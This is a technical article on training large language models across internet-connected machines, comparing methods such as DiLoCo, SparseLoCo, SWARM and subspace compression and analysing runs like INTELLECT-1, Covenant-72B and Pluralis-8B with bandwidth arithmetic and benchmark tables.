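Limited bandwidth accounts for nearly all of the time it takes to exchange a full gradient over a home connection. Ookla's median latency for fixed lines is 9 milliseconds. In that time, a 60 Mbit/s connection can send about 34,000 numbers at 16 bits each, but a gradient has billions. Ookla's Speedtest usually measures the delay to a nearby server, and a message between continents may take a tenth of a second or more, but that is still negligible when the exchange lasts an hour.

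Latency becomes the constraint when machines exchange small messages very often, or when each message has to wait for the one before. Some all-reduce methods pass data around a ring, and with 1,000 machines this takes about 2,000 successive messages. At 50 milliseconds each, the delays add up to 100 seconds per step. Methods that pass data along a branching tree need far fewer successive messages.

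Tensor parallelism, which splits individual matrix multiplications among chips, is the method most sensitive to slow connections. The chips have to exchange results after every one or two multiplications, many times in each training step, so engineers use it only over the fastest links, such as NVLink. Extra cables can increase bandwidth but can't reduce the time a signal takes to cross an ocean.

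### The same limit inside data centres

Data centres reduce each chip's gradient traffic by dividing the model as well as the batch. Falcon-180B, a 180-billion-parameter model, was trained on 4,096 chips arranged as 64 replicas of 64 chips each. Each chip held only a sixty-fourth of the weights and averaged only the matching part of the gradient with its counterparts in other replicas.

But this also has a limit, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph set out to find. As models grow, the total arithmetic rises with the square of the number of parameters, while the arithmetic in each step rises more slowly. To finish in a fixed time, a larger run must complete each step faster by dividing it among more chips, which leaves each chip with smaller matrices to multiply. Multiplying two square matrices with sides of length d takes about 2d³ operations but moves only about 3d² numbers, so halving d cuts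 the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter. If the matrices are small enough, the chips spend most of their time waiting for data from other chips or from their own memory.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wrote a program that searches for the best way to divide a training run among a given number of chips. They found that with H100s, utilisation drops below 80% of what a single chip can sustain once a run exceeds about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. They assumed a three-month run, a model that uses all its weights for every token, 20 training tokens per parameter, chips that never fail, and a critical batch size that grows slowly, as the sixth root of training compute. The limit for the older A100 is slightly higher, at 3 × 10^28 FLOP, because Nvidia increased the H100's arithmetic speed by more than the speed of its links and memory.

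That is about four million times what a pool of home computers could do in three months with standard data parallelism, and about seven times the 3 × 10^27 FLOP that Epoch AI thought a gigawatt data centre could perform in December 2025.

Latency sets a harder limit, because a training step can't finish faster than its chain of matrix multiplications. Each layer adds four to the chain, counting both the forward and backward passes. If each takes at least 9 microseconds, a model with 120 layers needs at least 4.3 milliseconds per step, which allows about 1.8 billion steps in three months. With batches of 4 million tokens, that is enough to train a model of roughly 400 trillion parameters, using 2 × 10^31 FLOP, and adding more chips would not allow a larger one. If each multiplication instead had to wait 50 milliseconds for a message over the internet, the limit would be 65 billion parameters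 and about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, even with unlimited bandwidth.

The estimate of 2 × 10^28 FLOP depends heavily on how fast batches can grow. A few days before Erdil and Schneider-Joseph published, other researchers reported that the critical batch size rises roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* added this faster growth to the model, which raised the point where efficiency falls to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. Cost might limit training before that point, since even a 10^30 FLOP run would have cost more than a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices.

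## Synchronising rarely and sending less

A pool on the internet can cut the traffic of ordinary data parallelism by synchronising less often, sending fewer bits each time, or both. These shortcuts change the training, so the resulting model is usually somewhat worse than one trained with the same amount of computing in a data centre.

### Training alone between exchanges

The simplest way to exchange less often is to let each replica take many training steps alone and then average the replicas' weights. Researchers have invented this method several times, under names such as local SGD and federated averaging. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted it to language models. DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, works in rounds:

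1. Every replica copies the same shared weights.
2. Each replica trains alone, on its own share of the data, for H "inner" steps.
3. Each replica subtracts its new weights from the shared weights it started with. The difference is its pseudo-gradient.
4. The replicas exchange and average their pseudo-gradients.
5. An "outer" step uses the average to update the shared weights, and the next round starts from the result.

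The one-weight model from earlier shows the difference from ordinary training. Machine A has the example x = 1 with right answer 3, machine B has x = 2 with right answer 4, and both start at w = 1. If each takes two steps alone, A moves to 1.4 and then 1.72, while B moves to 1.8 and then 1.96. Their pseudo-gradients are −0.72 and −0.96, which average −0.84, so the simplest outer step takes the shared weight to 1.84. Ordinary data parallelism would have reached 1.9 in two steps, but it would have needed two exchanges instead of one.

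If A and B trained alone for much longer, A would settle at 3 and B at 2, and the average would be 2.5, but the weight that minimises their combined error is 2.2. Further rounds wouldn't help, because each would end at 2.5 again. Real replicas differ far less than this, since each trains on a large sample of similar text, but the same effect limits how long they can usefully train alone.

DiLoCo's inner steps use AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models, which adapts the step size for each weight. Its outer step uses momentum, which adds a decaying sum of earlier updates to the current one, so the weights move faster in directions that recur from round to round.

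Douillard and colleagues tested this on a model with 150 million parameters. They trained it normally for 24,000 steps, then ran eight replicas for 128 rounds of 500 steps. This reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 15.02. Ordinary data parallelism reached 15.30 with the same amount of computing and 500 times as much communication. A model trained with eight times as many small steps in sequence reached 14.72 but needed eight times as long. Synchronising every 1,000 steps rather than every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

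Synchronising once every H steps also raises the limit on a pool's useful computing speed by a factor of H. With H = 500, the limit for 60 Mbit/s uploads rises from 6.75 × 10^14 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 340 H100s at full speed. This assumes that each node can hold a full copy of the model and that machines keep computing during an exchange, which they don't in the original DiLoCo.

### INTELLECT-1

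The start-up Prime Intellect applied DiLoCo to a much larger model in 2024. According to the *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, 30 providers contributed servers to the run, which spanned five countries on three continents. At most 14 servers took part at once, each with eight H100s. The chips inside each server exchanged data over fast internal links, and the servers exchanged pseudo-gradients over the internet.

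Each server trained alone for about 38 minutes, or 100 steps, between exchanges. To shrink the pseudo-gradients, the software divided the range of values into 256 buckets and sent an 8-bit bucket number in place of each 32-bit value. The receiving server converted the numbers back to 32 bits before adding them, to keep rounding errors from building up. Exchanging a hundredth as often and sending a quarter as many bits each time reduced traffic 400-fold.

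The servers passed data around a ring, so the slowest link limited the speed of the whole ring. Connections ranged from 500 Mbit/s to 4 Gbit/s and sometimes slowed down for no apparent reason. A background program kept measuring them and looked for the order of servers that made the slowest link as fast as possible. New servers took 30 to 60 minutes to download the model. The organisers paused training during the download because they had seen small jumps in error when servers joined without a pause.

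An exchange took between one and seven minutes, depending on where the servers were. That is plausible, because with 14 servers and a 10-gigabyte pseudo-gradient, each server has to send about 18.6 gigabytes, which takes seven minutes at 350 Mbit/s. The servers spent 96% of their time computing when all were in the United States and 83% when they were spread across continents. Over a median home connection, an exchange would have taken about 44 minutes, which is longer than the servers trained between exchanges.

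INTELLECT-1 was a respectable model for the amount of computing used to train it. Epoch AI estimates that its overall capability was close to that of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small model from about the same time that took a similar amount of computing. It did less well on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where guessing scores 25%. Lidin and colleagues measured scores of 32.7% for INTELLECT-1 and 41.7% for Llama 2 7B, which Meta released in 2023 after training it in a data centre with about 40% more computing.

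### Exchanging in the background

INTELLECT-1's servers sat idle during each exchange. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) changes DiLoCo in three ways to avoid most of that waiting.

It divides the model's layers into fragments and exchanges one fragment at a time. With two fragments and H = 100, the replicas might exchange one at steps 100, 200 and so on, and the other at 150, 250 and so on. The total amount of data stays the same, but the connection carries it in smaller bursts. The replicas also keep training during each exchange. When the average arrives a few steps later, each replica blends it with its own weights, which have changed since the exchange began. Each number sent also has only four bits, one for its sign and three for its size.

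In the simulations, ordinary data parallelism needed 100 to 300 Gbit/s, while replicas that did all this needed only 1 to 5 Gbit/s to stay busy 95% of the time. Links between data centres can easily provide that, and *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* develops the approach for that use. However, 1 to 5 Gbit/s is still 18 to 88 times the median home upload speed.

DiLoCo also needs two thirds more memory for weights and optimiser data than ordinary training, because each replica keeps a copy of the shared weights and the outer momentum. Streaming DiLoCo can keep most of this extra data in the computer's main memory and load a fragment onto the chip only when needed.

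The main Streaming DiLoCo experiments used two replicas, and overlapping can harm training more when there are more. *LACCO* (2026) compared several versions on a model with 134 million parameters and 16 replicas. The final loss, another measure of prediction error, was 3.143 for plain DiLoCo, which waits for each exchange. It was 3.353 and 3.445 for two earlier overlapping methods, and 3.154 for LACCO's own. So a pool can hide most of the waiting with little increase in loss if it uses a suitable method.

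### Sending only the largest changes

Most of the numbers in a pseudo-gradient are small, and a replica can leave them out if it keeps track of what it omitted. *DeMo* (2024) applies this idea to training in which machines still exchange data at every step. Each machine adds its new gradient to a running total, sends the most significant part of that total, and subtracts what it sent. The rest stays in the total and may be sent later. To pick the significant part, DeMo first applies the discrete cosine transform, which is also used in JPEG compression. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) explains that the transform takes little compute and concentrates most of the information in a few numbers.

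SparseLoCo combines this kind of selection with DiLoCo's long stretches of independent training. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, define it with four updates per round:

total = β × leftover + pseudo-gradient

sent = Q(top-k(total))

new leftover = total − sent

new weights = old weights − α × average of what all replicas sent

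Top-k keeps the k values furthest from zero and drops the others. The quantiser Q rounds each remaining value to one of a few levels. Carrying the leftover forward is called error feedback. The factor β, usually 0.95, makes old leftovers fade slowly. The outer learning rate α sets how far the shared weights move.

Suppose a replica has four weights and sends one unrounded value per round. Its first pseudo-gradient is (6, 1, −4, 2), so it sends the 6 and keeps (0, 1, −4, 2). If the next pseudo-gradient is (2, 1, −3, 2), adding it to 0.95 times the kept values gives (2, 1.95, −6.8, 3.9), and the replica sends −6.8. The third weight's change wasn't sent in the first round, but it accumulated until it was the largest.

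The leftovers also do much of the work of DiLoCo's outer momentum, since both carry information from earlier rounds into later ones. Sarfi and colleagues found that removing the momentum from DiLoCo raised the loss of a 512-million-parameter model from 2.76 to 2.87. SparseLoCo has no outer momentum, yet reached 2.70. This table compares the methods on that model, with eight replicas and 15 inner steps for the methods that use them:

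| Method | Sent per exchange | Exchanges | Total sent | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | 2.5 TB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| DeMo | 10 MB | 2,445 | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo, sending 0.78% of values | 5.5 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |
| SparseLoCo, sending 3.12% of values | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |

The Covenant-72B run used SparseLoCo with a setting between those two. It divided the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sent 64 values from each. Each value took 2 bits for its size, which allows four levels, and 12 bits for its position in the block, because 2^12 = 4,096. A block therefore took 64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits. Sending the whole block at 32 bits per value would have taken 131,072 bits, 146 times as much. A more efficient code could in theory record each position in about 7.4 bits, but Lidin and colleagues found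 that getting close to this took too much processing.

DeMo has also had a large trial, in which the company Nous Research trained Consilience 40B, a model with 40 billion parameters, on 1.2 trillion tokens. This took about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly five times the computing used for INTELLECT-1. Yet Lidin and colleagues tested a version from the project's first run and found that it scored below INTELLECT-1 on all seven of their benchmarks. Its 24.2% on MMLU was no better than guessing. It isn't clear that DeMo caused the low scores, because the two models also differed in design and training data. Lidin and colleagues had also developed a competing model, though they used standard public tests.

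### What more replicas cost

A large pool has many participants, and DiLoCo works less well as the number of replicas grows. Charles, Teston and colleagues at Google measured this in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models of various sizes with 30 inner steps per round and split the same total number of training tokens among the replicas, however many there were. The table shows how much higher or lower the loss was than with ordinary data parallelism.

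| Parameters | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.2% | not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

More replicas raised the loss, but generally by less in larger models. Charles and colleagues fitted several formulas to the results up to 2.4 billion parameters. The simplest one, for N parameters and M replicas, is

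loss ≈ 19.2 × N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116

To cancel the effect of M replicas on loss, the model must be larger by a factor of M^(0.0116 ÷ 0.0985), or M^0.118. Under Chinchilla scaling, computing grows with the square of model size, so training takes M^0.236 times as much computing. That is 1.6 times as much for 8 replicas and about 9 times as much for 10,000. By the same conversion, offsetting each extra 1% of loss takes a little over 20% more computing.

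Epoch AI reads the results as a 1.5-fold loss of computing at 8 replicas and "naively" extends this to a sixfold loss at 10,000. The sixfold figure follows if each eightfold increase in replicas multiplies the loss by 1.5. Epoch AI adds that a pool could make up for the loss by training for longer or recruiting more machines.

But 10,000 replicas is 1,250 times the largest number that Charles and colleagues tested, and their formulas give conflicting results at far smaller numbers. When they fitted a separate curve for each number of replicas, the curves for 4 and 8 replicas met the one for ordinary data parallelism at about 4 billion and 10 billion parameters respectively, which implies no penalty at those sizes. Yet the real models of those sizes still had a small penalty. Of the formulas that covered both size and replicas, the simple one above was the worst at predicting results left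 out of the fit. In the best one, the exponent of N depends on M. A rough fit to the published losses suggests that, at 10,000 replicas, this formula would give the absurd result that larger models perform worse than smaller ones.

Tests with more replicas have mostly found larger increases in loss than the simple formula predicts, which is 4% for 32 replicas. Sarfi and colleagues trained the 512-million-parameter model with 32 replicas and found that DiLoCo's loss was 5% above that of ordinary data parallelism when DiLoCo used 15 inner steps, and 13% above it with 100. SparseLoCo's best results were 3% and 12%. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 128 replicas of a 178-million-parameter model. The formula predicts a 6% increase for 128 replicas, but the loss was 16.5% higher, equivalent to wasting more than 95% of the computing.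 IsoLoCo, which evens out the combined update so that a few strong directions don't dominate it, reduced the increase to 9.7%.

Part of the trouble is that the replicas share a fixed batch. With 128 replicas, each had only 4,096 tokens per step, or two passages of text, which makes its gradients noisy. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) analyses a simplified form of DiLoCo and finds that, for the same total batch, several replicas generate more noise than one. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) traces the lost quality to the inner optimiser, which has to set its step sizes from its own replica's data alone. A larger model could use larger batches, but even a batch of 60 million tokens would give 10,000 replicas only 6,000 each.

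The benefit of size is also uncertain. Charles and colleagues found that larger models were harmed less by long gaps between exchanges. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports the opposite. Going from 100 to 1,000 inner steps made little difference to a model of 160 million parameters but clearly harmed models of 600 million and 1.5 billion. But the smallest model was trained on different text, so size may not be the cause.

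The sixfold figure is therefore a guess. The experiments with dozens of replicas suggest that it is too low for small models, and nobody in these studies tried anything close to 10,000 replicas of a large model. A pool can avoid the problem by using fewer, more powerful replicas, as Covenant-72B did.

### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI published its 72.7-billion-parameter model, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, in March 2026. Training took roughly 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 but less than a tenth as much as Llama 3 70B.

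In each round, the participants, or peers, trained alone for 30 steps in a fixed window of 20 minutes. Each peer then uploaded its compressed pseudo-gradient to its own storage space at Cloudflare, an internet services company. A scoring system chose up to 20 uploads, and every peer downloaded those and applied their average. An average of 24.4 peers submitted an update each round, and the system used 16.9 of those updates. At least 70 different peers contributed over the run.

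Lidin and colleagues report that everything outside the training window took 70 seconds per round, so the peers spent 94.5% of their time computing. At that pace, the run's 6,190 rounds would have taken 91 days. When fewer peers than expected took part, the organisers stretched out the learning rate's decay schedule. When the loss stopped improving late in the run, they reduced the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65, which helped.

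Home computers could not realistically take part. Sarfi and colleagues say that the eight B200 chips per peer are a suggestion and that any hardware with reasonable throughput would do, but the model was too large for a home PC. At 16 bytes per parameter, one replica needs nearly 1.2 terabytes of memory, as much as 49 graphics cards with 24 GB each. Even with enough memory, an RTX 4090 running at 40% of its rated speed would need about 22 hours to do the work expected of a peer in one 20-minute window.

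The same settings give the network's speed. In each window, a peer processed 11.8 million tokens, which takes 5.1 × 10^18 FLOP. Dividing by the window's length gives 4.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s per peer, or 8.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s for 20 peers. Epoch AI's figure for the network, 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, is ten times higher and is probably a mistake, since the whole run would have taken only six days at that speed. On the lower figure, a frontier data centre was about 3,500 times as fast as the network, rather than 300 times. The network was also much slower than the stricter native estimate for Folding@home in 2020, though that estimate was of rated speed rather than useful work.

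Lidin and colleagues compared the finished model with older ones on seven benchmarks. The table shows four of them, along with training compute estimated from each model's parameter and token counts.

| Model | Trained over | Computing, FLOP | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% | 44.8% | 70.3% | 63.3% |
| Consilience 40B | Internet | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% | 31.1% | 63.7% | 57.0% |
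| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% | 56.8% | 80.6% | 75.9% |
| LLM360 K2 | Data centre | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5% | 53.8% | 82.9% | 76.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | Data centre | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% | 57.4% | 84.3% | 80.4% |

Covenant-72B is far ahead of the earlier pooled models and roughly level with the two data-centre models of its size. Of the seven benchmarks, it beat K2 on three and Llama 2 70B on two, and it used a little over half as much computing as Llama 2. But Llama 2 came out in July 2023, and the paper on K2 dates from January 2025. Developers have learned a lot about choosing training data since Llama 2, and the choice can matter a great deal. A final stage of training Covenant-72B on 14 billion tokens of better material, about 1% of the total, raised its MMLU score from 62.5% to 67.1%. A fair test of the training method would need a data-centre model trained on the same data,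 which Sarfi and colleagues say would have cost too much.

Small experiments suggest that the method made Covenant's model worse than ordinary data parallelism would have. In the experiment closest in scale, which trained a 2-billion-parameter model with 16 replicas, SparseLoCo's loss was 0.9% higher than that of ordinary data parallelism. But that experiment sent 6.25% of the values, four times the share in the Covenant run. With Covenant's share and 16 replicas, the 512-million-parameter model's loss was 2.6% higher with 15 inner steps and 8.6% higher with 50. Covenant used 30. A small model would need about 1.7 to 5 times as much computing to make up those differences. The penalty for a 72-billion-parameter model may be much smaller, but nobody has measured it.

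### Do the transfers fit in 70 seconds?

Covenant reportedly takes 70 seconds to compress, exchange and apply its updates, which is hard to reconcile with their size. At 14 bits for each value sent, a compressed pseudo-gradient is just under 2 gigabytes. With 20 contributors, each peer uploads one of these and downloads 19 others, which total about 38 gigabytes. Lidin and colleagues report connection speeds of at most 110 Mbit/s for uploads and 500 Mbit/s for downloads. At those speeds, the upload would take 145 seconds and the downloads 605 seconds.

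The figure seems to come from Sarfi and colleagues, who measured the 70 seconds on one test machine. They say this machine never exceeded those speeds, whereas Lidin and colleagues describe them as an assumed limit. Better compression wouldn't close the gap, because the upload alone would take 97 seconds even if the positions were encoded as compactly as possible.

If the speeds were really in megabytes per second, the upload would take 18 seconds and the downloads 76. The times would be almost the same if the speeds applied to each of a server's eight chips separately. Either reading comes close to 70 seconds, and with the average of 16.9 contributors the downloads would take only 63. For an earlier test of a model with 8 billion parameters, Sarfi and colleagues report 12 seconds for exchanges with 15 peers. With the same compression, the stated speeds would give 16 seconds for the upload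 and 49 for the downloads, while megabytes would give 2 and 6, much closer to the reported time. A mistake in the units is therefore a plausible explanation, but neither paper mentions one or says that the speeds are per chip.

The correct unit affects how well the method would work on ordinary connections. If the speeds are correct as printed, the peers would have spent only 62% to 66% of their time computing, not 94.5%. If the speeds are in megabytes per second, the peers had connections of about 4 Gbit/s, which are common in data centres but rare in homes. On a median home line, the downloads for one round would take about 47 minutes.

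Adding more peers makes the downloads larger. In an ordinary all-reduce, every machine sends values for the same weights, so the machines can add them up along the way, and the total is no bigger than one update. With SparseLoCo, each peer picks its own 64 values from every block, and these may belong to different weights from the ones other peers picked. In Covenant's design, each peer therefore downloads every other peer's list separately:

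download per round = (contributors − 1) × 2 gigabytes

With 100 contributors, each peer would download about 200 gigabytes, and with 10,000, about 20 terabytes. Above roughly 75 contributors, a peer would download less if everyone exchanged complete 8-bit updates, as INTELLECT-1's servers did, but it would have to upload far more than 2 gigabytes.

A central server could add up the lists and send everyone a single total. The total would cover more of the weights as more peers contributed, but it could never be larger than one complete update. This would cap each peer's download, but peers would have to rely on whoever ran the server.

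## Dividing one model among small machines

DiLoCo and SparseLoCo reduce traffic, but each replica still has to hold the whole model, and a consumer graphics card can't hold a large one. Training with the AdamW optimiser takes 16 bytes per parameter to store four 32-bit numbers: the weight, its gradient and two running averages that the optimiser keeps. A model with 8.6 billion parameters needs 138 GB, or at least six cards with 24 GB each, not counting intermediate results.

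Long points out that one layer of Llama 3 70B takes up only about 2 GB at 16 bits. With its gradients and optimiser data it needs roughly 14 GB, which fits on a 24 GB card, so 80 cards could hold one copy of the model, with one layer on each. The difficulty is getting the cards to work together over home internet connections.

### Spreading experts across machines

*Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts* (Ryabinin and Gusev, 2020) was an early proposal to divide a mixture-of-experts model among volunteers' PCs. Some layers of such a model contain many interchangeable sub-networks, called experts, and a small gating network picks a few of them to process each input. Experts in the same layer don't depend on one another's results, so each PC could hold a few of them.

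Learning@home is designed for between a thousand and a million PCs with 2 to 12 GB of graphics memory and connections of 100 Mbit/s, and 5% to 20% of the machines are expected to fail at least once a day. The model is divided into sub-networks called experts, and each input uses only a few of them. Participants find experts through a distributed hash table, a directory that the machines store among themselves, as file-sharing networks do. If a chosen expert doesn't respond in time, the system averages the outputs of the others. Machines also start on new batches while waiting for old ones to finish. Some updates are therefore computed from slightly outdated weights, but this does less harm than in an ordinary network because two inputs often use different experts.

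The tests were small. On four graphics cards with artificial delays, the system kept nearly its full speed as delays approached 200 milliseconds. A small language model with 256 experts still learned with average delays of one second and a tenth of requests failing. The failures slightly improved the model, probably because they kept it from memorising a small dataset.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs*, combined this idea with long stretches of independent training. In their method, SPES, each node trains the parts of the model that all inputs use, plus its own experts, and leaves the other experts frozen until the next exchange. If the model has S shared parameters and E expert parameters, of which the node trains e, then

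numbers stored per node = 4S + E + 3e

DiLoCo would store 4S + 4E. For a model with 2 billion parameters spread over 16 cards, SPES reduced memory use from 55 GB to 35 GB per card. When 1-billion-parameter models were trained on the same data, SPES averaged 51.0% on eight benchmarks, against 50.0% for centralised training and 49.8% for DiLoCo.

The E in the formula limits how far this can go, since every node still stores a copy of every expert. At 4 bytes per weight, a 24 GB card could not help train a model with more than 6 billion parameters, however many other cards joined. Zhang and colleagues' 16 cards communicated over 17 Gbit/s Ethernet, about 300 times the speed of a median home upload, although their paper describes the cards as training "over internet connections".

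### Why wider models suit slow links

Pipeline parallelism avoids that limit because each machine stores only one group of layers, called a stage. Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) argued in *SWARM Parallelism* that traffic between stages becomes easier to handle as models grow.

The paper's argument rests on the same arithmetic that limits data centres. When the sides of two square matrices double, multiplying them takes eight times as much work but involves only four times as much data. The paper calls this the square-cube law. In a language model, the relevant size is the width, which is how many numbers represent each token between layers. For a fixed number of tokens, doubling the width doubles the traffic and roughly quadruples the arithmetic. In both cases, the machine does twice as much computing for each number it sends. In data parallelism, computing and traffic both grow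 in proportion to the model's size, so enlarging the model doesn't change the ratio between them.

Ryabinin and colleagues measured the effect on V100 chips with 500 Mbit/s connections. The table shows the share of time the chips spent computing, with and without a round-trip delay typical between machines on different continents.

| Model width | No added delay | 100 ms delay |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (BERT base) | 18% | 3% |
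| 4,096 | 32% | 15% |
| 12,288 (GPT-3) | 82% | 60% |

A newer, faster chip would spend more of its time waiting for the same connection. Wide layers also take more memory. A layer of GPT-3's width has about 1.8 billion weights and needs 29 GB for the weights, gradients and optimizer state, so a 24 GB card could train it only by keeping some of that data in the computer's main memory.

An ordinary pipeline also stops whenever one machine drops out. SWARM therefore gives each stage to several machines and chooses a new route for every microbatch, a small part of a batch that moves through the pipeline together. Faster machines get more work, and if one fails, another with the same layers takes over. Every few minutes, a machine can also move from the least busy stage to the busiest. In the last hour of a simulation based on 32 hours of real departures and arrivals, the pipeline ran at 89% of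 the best possible speed with these moves and 45% without them.

Their largest test used 400 low-power T4 chips, rented cheaply on condition that the cloud provider could take them back at any time. Over about four weeks, the model learned at much the same rate per step as one trained on 128 A100s with ordinary data parallelism. The model was unusual in using each set of layer weights 16 times, so it had 1 billion parameters but needed as much arithmetic as a model with 13 billion. The T4s processed 92% as many examples as they could have with a perfect network connection, compared with only 46% for a model with ordinary layers.

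### Compressing the signal between layers

For a typical modern model, the intermediate results are too large for a home connection. Pluralis-8B, the 8.6-billion-parameter model that Avraham and colleagues trained, has a width of 5,120 and reads sequences of 4,096 tokens. With one sequence per microbatch, each stage has to send the next

4,096 × 5,120 × 32 bits ≈ 671 Mbit

This takes 3.4 seconds at 200 Mbit/s, while a machine in the middle of the pipeline typically took less than 0.3 seconds to compute.

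The methods used to compress gradients work poorly on intermediate results. When replicas compress their gradients separately, the errors can partly cancel in the average, but an error in the intermediate results passes into every later layer and can grow. Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) found in *Subspace Networks* that a model stopped learning properly when they compressed its intermediate results 100-fold by keeping only the largest values or using a general low-rank approximation. Rounding can't achieve 100-fold compression, since each 16-bit number still needs at least one bit.

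They changed the model instead, so that a short message could reproduce the full signal exactly. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each token starts as a list of numbers, and every layer adds to those numbers. Their method allows layers to add only combinations of a few fixed lists, which every machine stores.

Suppose the list has four numbers and one permitted direction, (1, 2, 0, −1). A token starts as (3, 0, 5, 2), which every machine can look up. After several layers its list is (7, 8, 5, −2). The total change is (4, 8, 0, −4), or 4 times the permitted direction, so the sender transmits the single number 4 and the receiver reconstructs the whole list. The same method can compress the gradients sent back along the chain. Pluralis-8B has about 51 permitted directions for its 5,120 numbers, which cuts the 671 Mbit to 6.7 Mbit.

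The restriction applies only to the weights that write each layer's output and to the part of each token's starting list that changes during training. Ramasinghe and colleagues found that the output weights of ordinary models drift towards a small set of directions during training even without the restriction. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model over simulated 80 Mbit/s links, and it processed 592 tokens per second, compared with 36 over the same links without compression. Over 100 Gbit/s links, the speed was 603 tokens per second. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 64 cloud chips in four regions, with links as slow as 60 Mbit/s, and matched the speed of chips in a single region. Without compression, training was 13 times slower.

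These tests are better evidence for the gain in speed than for the effect on quality. In one of the longer runs, a 640-million-parameter model reached a perplexity of 12.53 after 12 billion tokens, slightly better than the 12.61 of the same model without compression. That is encouraging, but the model was small. *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (2026) criticises the method as intrusive, because it restricts the weights and needs a modified optimiser, and proposes that the model learn its own compression during training. Pluralis-8B no longer needed the modified optimiser, because Avraham's team built the restriction into the shape of the weights. Its 8.6 billion parameters correspond to about 12 billion in an unrestricted model, but nobody has trained that larger model for comparison.

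If the quality holds up, the method removes much of the bandwidth problem. Each machine in the middle of the pipeline uploads two compressed signals per sequence, one forward and one back, so a 60 Mbit/s upload can handle about 4.5 sequences per second. For a stage with 900 million parameters, roughly the size of those in Pluralis-8B, this allows 10^14 useful FLOP/s per machine, more than an RTX 4090 is likely to sustain. Standard data parallelism could use 6.75 × 10^14 FLOP/s over the same connections, but that limit applied to the entire pool, whereas here the total limit rises with each machine added.

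### Averaging a few weights at a time

Several machines hold copies of each stage and must keep them similar. Averaging gradients at every step would again require them to exchange too much data. In Pluralis-8B, each machine instead updates its copy using only its own gradients. Every 20 steps, the machines that share a stage average a different 5% of their weights, so they cover all the weights in 400 steps. For a middle stage, each round involves about 1.45 gigabits per machine, rather than the 29 gigabits needed to average all the weights at once.

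The averaging runs in the background while each machine keeps training. Weights change slowly, so an average that arrives a few steps late is still useful. Doing this with gradients would be risky because they change sharply from one step to the next. When the average arrives, the machine subtracts the weight it had at the start of the round and adds the difference to its current weight. Copying the average instead would erase the machine's recent progress. Suppose a weight is 1.0 when a round starts, the machine's own training moves it to 1.1, and the average turns out to be 1.3. The correction is 0.3, so the new weight is 1.4.

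Because the copies differ between rounds, a microbatch's backward pass must also use the same machines as its forward pass. When Avraham and colleagues let the backward pass use other copies in a test with a 1-billion-parameter model, the loss was about 0.4 higher after 8,000 steps, which is a large difference.

### The Pluralis-8B run

The company Pluralis carried out the run from 14 May to 23 June 2026, using software it called Agora, and trained on 500 billion tokens. It used only its own machines for the first 5,000 of 60,000 steps, then let contributors join.

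The model had seven stages. Programs called trainers, which need no graphics card, sent each microbatch through one machine per stage and carried the results from one machine to the next. The machines kept no results from the forward pass, so they had to repeat it before computing gradients, which took more computing but saved memory. Each trainer handled one microbatch at a time, and about 745 trainers ran at once to keep the machines busy.

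Pluralis capped the run at 60 contributors, and it filled up within two days. It stayed full after that, though machines kept leaving and being replaced. The run had 669 joins and 607 departures in total, including machines that left and came back, which implies an average stay of about three days. A new machine usually started with outdated weights, so it spent 400 steps receiving averages and another 100 training on real data before its own weights counted toward the averages. At about 50 seconds per step, this took about seven hours, roughly a tenth of an average stay.

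The run processed about 170,000 tokens per second despite this turnover. That is 4.2 tokens for every 10^12 operations the cards could have performed at their rated speed, 63% as many as a cluster of H100s achieved when training Llama 3.1 8B. Bandwidth above the minimum connection speed didn't help contributors do more work. Contributors with the longest delays processed about 40% fewer microbatches than those with the shortest, but they also tended to have slower cards, so delay may explain only part of the difference.

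The final training loss was 2.41. A comparison run on a dedicated cluster had a slightly lower loss at the same points in training, but it covered only the first 27,000 steps. Both runs used the same compression and sparse averaging, so the comparison measures the harm from unreliable machines and connections, which was small. It doesn't measure how much these methods, which made the run possible, raised the loss. Pluralis had planned the learning rate schedule for 154,900 steps, so the rate was still above 60% of its peak when training stopped. Letting it fall further would probably have improved the model.

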